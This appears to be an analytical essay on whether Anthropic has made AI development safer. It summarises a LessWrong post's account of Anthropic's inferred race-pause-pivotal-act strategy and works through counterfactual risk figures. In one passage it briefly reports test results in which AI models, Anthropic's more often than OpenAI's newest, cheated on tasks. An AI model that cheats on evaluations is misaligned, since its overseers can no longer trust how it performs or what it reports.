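*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous post published on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, tries to infer Anthropic's strategy from its behaviour. In its account, the company first races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It then pauses and uses up its lead on research into making AI do what people intend. Finally, it lets AI improve itself rapidly and gambles on a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that would end the danger from other people's AI.

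CA23 considers this strategy deeply flawed but argues that commercial success is very useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 also says the plan is one of the few that anyone has worked out in full, and that it might be the best available if the risk of AI pursuing the wrong goals is negligible. CA23 adds that Anthropic's models obviously misbehave less in everyday use than OpenAI's. Gray Swan's results cast doubt on that, at least for cheating, since OpenAI's newest models cheated less often than Anthropic's.

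The most concrete objection is that Anthropic's lead would be too short for a pause to achieve much. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month when Anthropic reaches the point where it should pause. A rival would catch up if Anthropic paused for longer, and a month is very little time to solve a problem researchers have worked on for years. In the early race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the size of the leader's lead also limits how careful it can be. Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity lasted two or three months at most in 2026, so CA23's estimate is pessimistic but not absurd.

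Anthropic has not announced such a plan, and such a plan would contradict Amodei's account of the race to the top. He now wants laws and agreements that would slow all the leading developers together. If those succeed, Anthropic won't need a lead to pause, but if they fail, then whatever the company intended, its position will look much like the one CA23 describes.

### If nobody had founded Anthropic

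Amodei's final defence is that the world would have been more dangerous without Anthropic. The November essay argues that many organisations can build powerful AI, so the risk depends on how they build it. It also argues that a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On this view, if Anthropic had stayed out, the race would have been left to less careful developers.

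Judging this requires knowing how much safer Anthropic made other developers at any given speed and how much danger it added by speeding up the race. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe would have been 20% without Anthropic, and that the company's example and research reduced it by a quarter, to 15%. The world is then better off as long as the faster race raises that 15% by less than a third. An increase of a fifth would bring the risk to 18%, but an increase of half would bring it to 22.5%, and Anthropic would have made things worse even though it made every developer more careful.

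Nobody can observe either number, because nobody can rerun the years since 2021 without Anthropic. It is also unclear what would have happened in its absence. The founders might have stayed at OpenAI, where they could have made it more cautious, helped it move faster, or both. Anthropic's investors might have funded a less careful startup. If Anthropic took the place of a company like xAI, it probably did some good, but if it just added one more competitor, the case that it did good is much weaker.

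OpenAI and Google would have competed anyway. OpenAI launched ChatGPT while Anthropic was holding Claude back, so it wasn't responding to an Anthropic product, though it may have expected one. It is therefore fairly safe to claim that others would have built powerful AI without Anthropic, but much less clear when they would have done so. If Anthropic brought the most dangerous models forward by even a year, safety researchers lost a year of preparation, even though someone else would have built those models eventually.

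The answer may also differ between the past and the present. If Anthropic closed today, its rivals would face less pressure, but they would also hire its researchers and rent its computers. Zarkesh has doubts about the company's record, but he thinks it is now in an extraordinary position to do good and wants it to use that position to cooperate.

Everyone who has testified so far has a reason to favour one side. Amodei runs a company worth well over a trillion dollars and wrote his October defence days before its prospectus became public. His critics include advocates, executives of competing businesses and researchers explaining why they quit. Their concessions against their own side therefore deserve more weight than their other claims. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. Zarkesh and CA23 concede that Anthropic has improved safety in the industry, or probably has. Both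 effects are very likely real, and the dispute is about which is larger. Zarkesh finds Anthropic's net impact on the world hard to justify, while Amodei is proud of its record.

The people at OpenAI and Google who decided when to release models and how long to test them would be better witnesses. They know whether a particular Claude release made them hurry, and whether an Anthropic safeguard ever persuaded them to wait. Internal messages from the time would be even more convincing, because the people writing them would not have been trying to settle an argument about Anthropic.
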